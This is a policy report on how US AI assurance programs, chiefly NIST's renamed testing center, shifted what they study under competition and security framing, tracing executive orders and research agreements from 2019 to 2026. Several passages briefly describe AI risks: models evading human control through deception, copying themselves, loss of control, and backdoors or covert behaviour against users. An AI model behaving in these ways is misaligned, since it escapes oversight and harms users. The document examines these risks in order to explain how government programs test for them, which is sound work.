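# How competition and security framing shaped what US government AI assurance programs study

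## The programs and the three ways of justifying them

The United States government tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems, pays for research on why they fail, and publishes advice on how to test and run them. This work, known as assurance, is meant to give grounds for trusting an AI system. A handful of civilian and military agencies do it. Since about 2019, officials have increasingly justified it by citing rivalry with China and national security. They have also justified it, most plainly in 2023, as protection for the people who use AI or are subject to its decisions.

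### Testing, research and guidance

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, includes a comparison to car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls and measures the effects on the dummies. The agency's researchers analyze the data, share them with the public and set national standards.

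A test result applies only to the version tested, so a new AI model needs its own test, just as next year's car needs a new crash test. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's AI testing center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center.

In AI, research funding goes to university and company teams who study, for example, why a few altered pixels can make an image classifier misread a road sign. This is like paying an engineering laboratory to find out why seat belts break ribs. The work may take years without determining whether any car now on sale is safe, but testers need it to know where to put the sensors on a crash-test dummy.

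Guidance is the written procedure for a test. For a car crash test, it specifies how fast the car should be going, where the dummy sits, and what counts as a serious injury, so that two laboratories can test the same car and get comparable results. A current AI example is a NIST draft on measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

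### Who does the work

NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency, not a regulator. Most of its work concerns physical things such as materials, fire safety and timekeeping. Its *Super intelligence* page (2017, revised 2026) lists its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices.

The center is a small unit inside NIST, with about $10 million a year, and it is the part of the government that AI companies deal with most directly on testing. It evaluates advanced commercial models, and it works with the rest of NIST on guidelines. It has had three names:

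- **AI Safety Institute (AISI).** The Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023, the date that Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gives.
- **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced this name on June 3, 2025.
- **Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).** This name was in use by October 12, 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

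The third name probably follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, and that the White House announced the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they had written "artificial intelligence". In technical usage, superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A government page about "SI systems" is therefore about AI systems, including ordinary ones.

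The Defense Department, which Trump has renamed the Department of War by executive order, buys and builds AI for its own use, so it needs to know whether a system will work for a soldier or an analyst. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022, exists mainly to get data tools and AI into use across the armed forces. The office also writes test methods and assessment tools for the people running AI projects. These two jobs can conflict, because a demanding test can delay the adoption the office is supposed to speed up.

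Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the offices buying weapons would judge whether the weapons worked. The director has no duty to promote anything. In an operational test, the troops who would use the equipment try it under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The armed services run these tests, and the director approves the plans for major programs and reports the results to the Secretary and to Congress. The director encounters AI largely as a component, such as software that picks out targets for a weapon already under test.

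Three further agencies mostly pay other people to do research:

- **The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)** funds teams in universities and companies to attack a technical problem of military interest, usually for a few years at a time and toward goals that a program manager has set.
- **The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA)** does much the same for the intelligence agencies, from within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
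- **The National Science Foundation (NSF)** is a civilian agency that gives grants, mainly to universities, and relies on outside scientists to review the proposals.

These bodies do work together. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among the partners with which it develops evaluation methods and conducts tests. Their division of labor still affects how soon a policy's effects appear. A new priority at the center can show up in the next model it tests. At DARPA or NSF, the same priority would have to go through new programs and grants, while teams finish the work that earlier officials funded.

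### Voluntary testing and its limits

None of these bodies licenses AI models. The center tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with it on evaluations before it was renamed, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, shortly before he renamed the center, Lutnick said that people want a place to go to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

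The comparison with cars is limited because the center has less legal authority than the highway safety agency. Neither approves products before they go on sale, but carmakers must certify their own vehicles against legally binding standards, and the agency can order a recall. The center's guidelines are not binding, and it cannot recall a model.

In June 2026 Trump set out a more formal but still voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies first develop a classified benchmark of models' capabilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence and code-breaking service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing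 it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An analysis in Just Security points out that Trump had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which he did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Ten days after he signed the order, events made "voluntary" harder to take at face value. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter, issued under Lutnick, instructing it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

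The export control had much the same effect for three weeks as a licensing requirement for publication, though it is a different legal instrument. Developers that remember it have a reason to cooperate with government testers, whether or not any agreement mentions it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, accordingly calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, judges the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check that judgment, or the official description, against the text. It is safest to say that companies take part without a legal duty to do so, and that the largest have had reason to worry about refusing since June 2026.

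### Competition, security and public protection

A framing is the reason that officials put first when they explain why a program exists. Three of them recur in American AI policy.

Competition framing presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against rival states, above all China. The government's AI website, under the heading *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence".

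Security framing presents AI risk mainly as a threat to the nation from adversaries, weapons or cyberattack. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the center's second name, has the center focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Public-protection framing presents AI risk mainly as harm to the people who use AI or are subject to its decisions. In London in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute and spoke of a duty to adopt AI in a way that "protects the public from potential harm", MeriTalk reported.

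Officials rarely use only one of these justifications. In the June 2026 order, Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", combining security and competition. The Biden administration also gave reasons besides protecting the public. In the Department of Commerce (2023) announcement of the institute, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also wanted the country to be a global leader in AI, and the institute's first tasks included standards for security as well as safety. So it would be a mistake to assign each administration one framing and infer everything else from it.

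The security and competition framings call for different tests. Testing whether a model would help an untrained person make a chemical weapon fits the security framing, regardless of who built the model. A dangerous answer is as useful to a poisoner from a Californian system as from one made in Hangzhou, so a tester who cared only about weapons would examine both. Ranking American models against Chinese ones on programming problems fits the competition framing. That ranking doesn't measure danger, because two harmless models could produce the same ranking as two harmful ones. The center's current list of duties includes both kinds of work, with tests for weapons and cyber risks in one item and assessments of "the state of international SI competition" in another.

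A third evaluator might check whether tenant-screening software rejects qualified applicants because of their race. This check has no clear connection to foreign adversaries or competition, so only the public-protection framing gives an obvious reason to pay for it. That makes this kind of work useful to watch. Akin Gump's summary of the institute's original tasks in 2023 included mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling AI that preserves privacy.

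Other work is harder to sort. A search for hidden backdoors in a Chinese model has a real security purpose, since an American hospital or bank might install the model. It also suits an official who wants American companies to outsell Chinese ones. An observer can learn more about the purpose from the choice of models than from the test itself. NIST's published work on the statistics of evaluating language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fits any framing, because an evaluator needs sound statistics whether the subject is nerve agents, programming or rent.

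### Words and work

From the week the center was renamed, observers disagreed about what the change of language meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the new name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

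Carvao and MacKenzie were both reacting to an announcement, Carvao a month later and MacKenzie within days. By then the center had had little time to do anything under its new name that they could examine.

The center's third name is a reason not to read too much into its second. The current list of duties matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and references to the rest of NIST have changed slightly. The third name therefore brought no new tasks on paper. An agency can also quietly stop funding a line of research while keeping its name and mission statement.

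The question is whether the change in justification changed what the agencies studied, and which safety questions gained or lost money and attention as a result. The useful evidence is in the agencies' instructions, funding, projects and published results, rather than in speeches. Even there, timing can mislead, because the models were changing in the same years as the language. For example, whatever its officials think about China, an agency has good reason to run more cyber tests once a model can find unknown flaws in software.

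## How a frame could decide what gets tested

An official can change the stated reason for a program without changing any of its tests. A new reason given in a speech or an order affects the tests only if it influences the people who choose what to study. Communication research, security studies and the sociology of science each describe part of how that could happen.

### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the usual definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of the problem. A complete frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

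Competition framing has the same parts: the problem is that the United States might lose its lead in AI, the cause is Chinese progress, the judgment is that democracies ought to lead, and the remedy is to build faster. It leaves out harm to the people AI systems assess, and Entman thinks such omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes.

He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that wording can change decisions. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but 22 percent chose it when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

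People answering that question had only the information in the question. A NIST engineer has training, colleagues and a half-finished project, so a new phrase in a press release should have less influence. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Counting mentions of China in an agency's documents therefore isn't enough to show that the frame changed what the agency tests, and someone would also have to examine the tests.

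### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a stronger effect, securitization, in *Security* (1998). They treated security as a type of politics that people can apply to almost any issue. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state or of something else the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the issue moves outside ordinary politics, and measures that people would normally resist become acceptable. Securitization affects what people notice, and also who decides, how fast they decide, and how much the public learns.

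*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions about survival, and regulation becomes very hard to defend.

Under this theory, though, an emergency could justify either skipping tests that delay a useful system or making companies hand over models for testing that they would rather keep to themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes an argument related to the first possibility, about race rhetoric and military safety thresholds. Some later scholars think the original theory dwelt too much on emergencies, and that security works mostly through routine, such as clearances, forms and surveillance tools. Their version seems to fit a small standards office better.

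### Undone science

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) examines research that civic groups think worthwhile but that nobody funds, finishes or pays attention to. One of its cases concerns people living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California. Residents suspected that the air was making them ill, so they collected samples over a few minutes in cheap devices called buckets, often while a plant was flaring gas or just after an accident. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality sampled for 24 hours every sixth day. Louisiana set its legal limits as averages over eight hours or a year.

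A resident could therefore show that benzene had spiked far above the limit, and an official could correctly reply that the limit did not apply to spikes. The standard determined which measurements counted, and little research examined whether short peaks harm health.

These four case studies rest mainly on interviews and observation, and Frickel and colleagues say they cannot determine how far the findings apply to other fields. They also call the pull of research toward the interests of powerful groups "only a tendency", because funders differ and some work needs little money. In AI, too, if the center drops a topic, the National Science Foundation, a charity or a company may still pay for research on it.

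### Research on the AI race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of talking about a race as well as those of an actual race. They warned that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also accepted that the talk reflected real events, including China's announced goals for leadership in AI. They did not measure what any agency did.

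*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how often American news articles about AI used language associated with four frames, including competition. It searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. An article counted toward the competition frame if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Only 3,207 of the articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four frames.

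| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was clearly the most common of the four, but the count is rough. It includes rivalry between companies, so some of the occurrences have nothing to do with China. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, more than any other outlet, while the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were not in the database. When the team read a sample of 250 articles, they found six that the search had arguably missed. At the same rate across all the AI articles, the search would have missed about 3,000, nearly as many as it found.

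Imbrie and colleagues mention concerns about biased systems, and about brittle ones that fail in unfamiliar conditions, only as possible frames for future study. Their figures therefore cannot show that competition crowded out public protection in the news, let alone in government testing. The figures do show that the language of a race was common years before Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, so his announcement did not introduce it.

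*Is technology governance changing* uses text analysis and time series to study how the American AI policy agenda emerged. Public discussion appeared to influence policymakers only when it was about AI in general or its role in the economy. Discussion of AI's social and ethical effects had no special influence. If that is right, work on discrimination probably needs a sponsor inside government and could easily end when that sponsor leaves.

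### Five routes from words to tests

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws on a theory in which shared visions of a technology shape institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. For AI testing, it makes sense to add to that list who does the work, what they may publish, and which models they can access.

A frame could affect testing by being written into an agency's mandate. When a president signs an order or a secretary announces a list of duties, the agency head turns it into a work plan, and staff have to fit their projects to that plan. In a small unit, a researcher who wants to test tenant-screening software needs a line in the plan that covers it, or a supervisor willing to interpret one broadly. The effect can also spread outside the agency, because once NIST publishes a method for measuring uplift, companies and contractors will probably use it too. Mandates are easy to find and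 compare, but their wording is often broad enough to permit nearly anything.

A frame could shape what gets tested through funding. Officials propose a budget and Congress decides what to provide. A program manager then writes a call for proposals, and university teams propose work the call will pay for. They train students in that work, and those students become the next applicants. *Undone science and social movements* makes the general point that moving funding between fields also changes what is known and unknown. Frickel and colleagues cite histories of whole disciplines that grew around military and industrial priorities while neglected subfields declined.

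The effects of a frame can take years to show, and budget totals can mislead. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Those figures cover AI in general, so they don't show whether the department spent more or less on testing whether its systems work.

New appointees bring their own sense of which questions matter. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the Biden administration's chip export controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. It also notes that under Trump, Michael Kratsios came to a senior AI post from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan came to one from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This doesn't prove that any appointee changed a particular test, but a director who has spent years on chips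 and China will find some proposals easier to approve than others.

Removing people can affect those who stay. Frickel and colleagues describe interviews with 41 American researchers about work they considered off limits. The researchers had usually learned the limits when someone attacked their own work or a colleague's, and some then avoided similar projects. The pressure in those cases often came from activists, such as animal rights groups. A government scientist who sees a colleague lose a job might also avoid similar work, and there would be no record of the proposals that scientist decided not to write.

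**Classification.** A report showing exactly how a model helped someone design a nerve agent is dangerous, so there is good reason to classify it. But then only people with clearances can check it or build on it. Officials may also prefer testers who already have clearances, which favors weapons and intelligence specialists over, say, experts in housing law. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to work out what the agencies study. If the center moved half its effort to classified cyber tests, its public output would shrink or shift toward milder subjects, and a reader might conclude that it had lost interest in security.

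Testing is voluntary, so what gets tested depends partly on what developers will agree to. A company may welcome a test for chemical weapons because government specialists know things its own staff do not, and because it does not want to release a model that helps people make such weapons. It has less reason to volunteer for a discrimination test whose results could become evidence in a lawsuit. Security framing may widen this gap by giving companies a patriotic reason to cooperate on security tests but not on others.

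Differences in access can also produce a pattern that looks like competition framing. The center can test a downloadable Chinese model without negotiating with anyone, but testing an unreleased American model requires an agreement, and perhaps a promise to keep some results private. Published evaluations might therefore lean toward Chinese models even if competition had no influence on what the center chose to test.

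### Rival explanations

The new language might not have changed the research. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A manager who believes that could protect an old project by rewriting its first paragraph in the new language. If the research did change, at least four other explanations are possible besides the framing.

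One alternative explanation is partisan objection to work on bias. Many Republicans see research on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation as a way to build progressive politics into software, and an administration that holds this view would want to cut that research regardless of what China did. The Biden administration's record partly supports this explanation. Transformer cites an Axios report that Biden's senior officials saw their whole AI policy as a way to keep China from getting ahead, yet the administration also gave its new institute the task of mitigating discrimination. Competition framing and bias work could evidently coexist, at least when competition policy was mostly about chips.

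Industry lobbying is harder to separate from framing because companies have used the frame to lobby. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found that OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

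Transformer mostly discloses the connections that could affect its account. The account draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also warned about race rhetoric in 2018, so the two sources are not independent. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed some of the groups that the account describes as influential under Biden. Companies also disagree with each other. Nvidia called export controls on chips "misguided", while Anthropic's chief executive asked for tighter ones.

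A third possibility is that agencies study what they can measure. To test hacking ability, an evaluator can give a model a computer with a known flaw and count how often it breaks in. Testing for discrimination requires a particular use, data on the people affected, and a definition of fairness that others will accept. Frickel and colleagues use the term "undoable science" in discussing chlorinated chemicals, which were too numerous for regulators to check one at a time. The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are at least as varied. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* lists excessive cost among the ordinary reasons that research never happens.

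If measurability is the cause, a narrowing should have begun before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some critics thought it had. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that Harris's London speech tied policy to "safe AI", even though Harris had called for attention to the full range of risks. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about attention and resources moving toward hypothetical future systems. Both were written by people who wanted different priorities, so they are a reason to check the agencies' earlier work but no substitute for doing so.

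Finally, the models may have become more dangerous. When chatbots could barely write a working program, there was little need to test whether they could attack a power company. Once a model can do it, an evaluator of any political outlook would want to know. In a small unit, this testing could also displace other topics even if nobody objected to them, because a person who spends the month on cyber tests can't spend it on privacy.

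### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should appear if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition framing | Agencies choose models by nationality and compare performance on tasks that pose no danger. These changes follow the change in official language. | Agencies apply the same tests to American and Chinese models, or the changes came before the language. |
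| Security framing | Cyber and weapons tests grow for models from every country. Topics without an adversary lose ground, including ones that neither party opposes, such as privacy. | Old projects continue under new descriptions, and neglected topics keep their staff and money. |
| Partisan objection to bias work | Work on bias and misinformation falls sharply after January 2025, while less controversial work on privacy and reliability survives. | Uncontroversial public-protection work falls just as far. |
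| Industry lobbying | Changes match companies' public requests. Tests that burden American developers shrink, even where they have security value. | Agencies add demanding tests of American models over the developers' objections. |
| Measurability | Narrowing begins before January 2025 and also occurs in other countries. Security risks that are hard to measure get little attention too. | Agencies abandon topics for which they already had workable tests. |
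| Growth in dangerous capabilities | New tests follow new abilities, whoever is in office. Testers give priority to the most capable models, wherever they come from. | Priorities change suddenly with an election, without any matching change in the models. |

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and operators in ways they cannot readily stop, could be an especially informative topic. It need not involve a foreign adversary, and it is hard to measure. If growing capabilities determine what programs study, work on loss of control would increase as models become better at acting on their own. Programs would neglect it if competition framing or ease of measurement determined their choices. The effect of security framing is harder to predict, because an official could describe a runaway system as a national threat in its own right.

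Lobbying and competition framing will often predict the same tests, since an American company gains when a government report finds its Chinese rival worse. Their predictions differ when a test is expensive or embarrassing for an American developer but useful to the country. The June 2026 export control on Anthropic's models is evidence that companies don't always get what they ask for, though it concerned access to the models rather than what the center tests.

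## What the orders told civilian agencies to study

NIST's instructions on AI have referred to rival states since 2019, when President Trump signed the first executive order on the subject. By October 2024, the Biden administration had ordered NIST's AI Safety Institute to test for cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behavior, and to cover discrimination "as appropriate". In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the cyber and weapons tests, left discrimination and autonomy off the center's list, and told the center to evaluate foreign models.

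### Competition language in 2019 and 2021

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on February 11, 2019. The order uses the phrase "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" three times, always for the threat from which agencies must protect American AI, and does not name China. Trump also ordered a separate plan for protecting the American lead, and officials could classify all of it.

Competition was also part of NIST's assignment. The agency had 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan had to cover the opportunities for American leadership in standard-setting and the obstacles to it. NIST staff working on reliability therefore had to consider the country's position as well, more than four years before the center existed.

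The 2019 order mentions few specific risks. Trump wanted standards that would make AI systems harder to attack, and he told agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties. He did not mention discrimination, misinformation, biological weapons or loss of control. He called for training workers but did not address those who might lose their jobs. Some of these gaps probably have little to do with framing. For example, no language model in early 2019 could have given anyone much help with a pathogen.

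The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the case for competition at far greater length. Congress created this advisory body in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and treated China as the main rival. They also argued that soldiers would not use AI systems they could not rely on, and that the public would not support such systems. They therefore recommended that NIST keep supplying and updating standards, performance measures and tools for judging AI systems. Another chapter covered privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The commission thus used competition as an argument for funding tests, including some that would protect the public.

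### The 2023 framework and the 2023 order

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had asked for one. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it includes a list of the characteristics that make a system trustworthy:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
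- fair, with harmful bias managed

Only "secure and resilient" is mainly about attackers, so an evaluator could apply most of this list to tenant-screening software without thinking about an adversary. The framework is the closest thing to a statement of what NIST's own specialists thought was worth checking before chatbots drew presidential attention.

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, two days before his administration announced the center. Its first paragraph warns of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition between companies and risks to national security. The eight principles that follow include ones on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. Biden also wanted the country to lead in AI, but he said leadership meant building safeguards as well as technology. He promised to promote safety principles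 with other nations, "including our competitors".

The tests that Biden ordered were narrower than his principles. NIST had to produce guidance and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) for measuring harmful capabilities, and the order's two examples were cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write a generative AI companion to its existing framework, covering systems that produce text and images. That assignment left more room for work on bias. The order's definition of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) did too, because it lists discriminatory outputs among those flaws.

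The strongest requirement in the 2023 order rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. Until NIST wrote its guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on these dangers:

- whether the model made it easier to develop or use biological weapons
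- whether it could find and exploit software flaws
- whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

This list does not include discrimination. The default reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations used in training, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

Biden's order also covered loss of control. It defined the models he was most concerned about by three examples of what they might do: help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The testing provisions therefore gave some support to critics who complained in 2023 that "safe AI" was crowding out other concerns, but the statement of principles gave them very little.

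### The October 2024 memorandum

A year later, Biden gave the center its first detailed list of tests in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He warned that if the government did not act quickly and responsibly, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) saw the memorandum as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, within days of the signing, so this reading was not based on hindsight about Trump.

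The memorandum made the center the main contact between the government and AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of advanced models before release. The tests had to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". In a separate sentence, the memorandum said testing should also, "as appropriate", address risks to civil rights, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

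The two instructions differ most clearly in their deadlines. If companies cooperated, the center had to test at least two unreleased models within 180 days for capabilities that might threaten national security. The White House told it to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The White House set no deadline or minimum number of models for discrimination tests, so a director with a small staff would do the security tests first.

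Results had to go to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser. The National Security Agency received a parallel order to build classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department received one to build classified tests for nuclear and radiological threats.

Some of the assignments were broader. The center had to advise developers on how to deal with people who use models to harass or impersonate others. Eight departments and agencies, including Commerce and the National Science Foundation, had to prioritize research on AI safety. That research could include ways of explaining what models do, protections for privacy and civil liberties, and methods of detecting and labeling fake images. The center also had to develop or recommend ways to measure models' abilities in science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The memorandum contains no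 instruction to use these measures to rank American models against Chinese ones, though they could later be used that way. In the passages surrounding the center's assignments, the stated concern about foreign states is that they would steal American technology.

The 180 days ran out on April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's second term.

### The rewritten research agreements

Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* on January 23, 2025, after revoking Biden's 2023 order. The new order is little more than a page long and doesn't direct NIST to run any tests. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted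 with the new policy.

Within weeks the new language had reached researchers. The center's consortium had more than 280 outside organizations, including companies and universities. Members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST, which is a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside organization. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reprinted the article. The Australian trade magazine B&T and the news digest Fast Feed's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* summarized it, each with details of its own. All three rely on Wired, so they don't independently confirm its report.

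| Change | Wording or instruction | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", from the skills expected of members | EMEA Tribune |
| Removed | Developing tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" | EMEA Tribune |
| Removed | "labeling synthetic content" | EMEA Tribune |
| Removed | Encouragement to find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality | B&T |
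| Inserted | A request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | EMEA Tribune |
| Inserted | An emphasis on "putting America first" | Fast Feed |

The phrases "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" come from the policy section of Trump's January order. Someone at NIST, or above it, evidently worked from the order when revising the agreement. This is unusually direct evidence that a president's wording can end up in instructions to researchers, in this case after about two months.

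The removed terms fit the partisan explanation better than the security one. A provenance tool records where an image or video came from, so viewers can tell whether a camera or an AI system made it. Anyone worried about foreign intelligence services has a reason to want one, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had supported research on labeling partly because fake videos could do strategic damage. "Ideological bias" was a Republican complaint about American companies. Of the reported changes, only the economic goal and the emphasis on America first have much to do with competition.

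B&T's description of the change as an instruction to "avoid considering" AI safety and fairness is stronger than the reported wording. A university team could still study fairness after "AI fairness" was deleted from a list of expected skills, although it could infer that NIST would probably not ask for it. The agreement also governed outside partners, not the center's own staff. In April, however, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

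NIST changed the consortium's published purpose more slowly. NIST (2023) wanted measurement techniques that would promote "development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use". In a notice of May 29, NIST (2026) wanted them to promote "the development and use of AI", without the words "trustworthy" and "responsible", and gave Trump's January 2025 order and his Action Plan among its reasons. In the current invitation to join, NIST wants them to promote "the development of super intelligence (SI)".

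The 2026 notice also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and announced a revised scope. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), a private body that coordinates standards, reports that existing members must sign an amendment accepting the changes. It says the consortium's activities include a group on chemical and biological security and one on documentation cards, which describe an AI system for its users. In its FAQ, NIST says much of the earlier work will continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

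### Lutnick's list of duties

Much of Lutnick's June 2025 list of duties for the center came from his predecessors. The center remained industry's main contact in the government, its agreements with developers remained voluntary, and it continued to lead unclassified evaluations for national security risks. The Department of Commerce statement lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the same order as Biden's memorandum.

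Lutnick's instructions drop "system autonomy", the fourth item in the 2024 list, and the sentence about privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. They tell the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, a word that could be used to exclude loss of control, since the worst versions of that risk have not happened. But "such as" introduces his list of risks, so a director could still argue that it permits testing for autonomy.

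The additions concern foreign countries. Lutnick gave the center three new kinds of work:

- comparing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, and tracking the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- searching adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors, "covert, malicious behavior" and foreign influence
- representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and helping to secure American dominance of AI standards

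The second of these restores some of what was lost when autonomy was deleted, but only for foreign models. Testing whether a model secretly acts against its user takes similar methods if a foreign government planted the behavior or if it arose by accident in training, and it can arise by accident in American models too.

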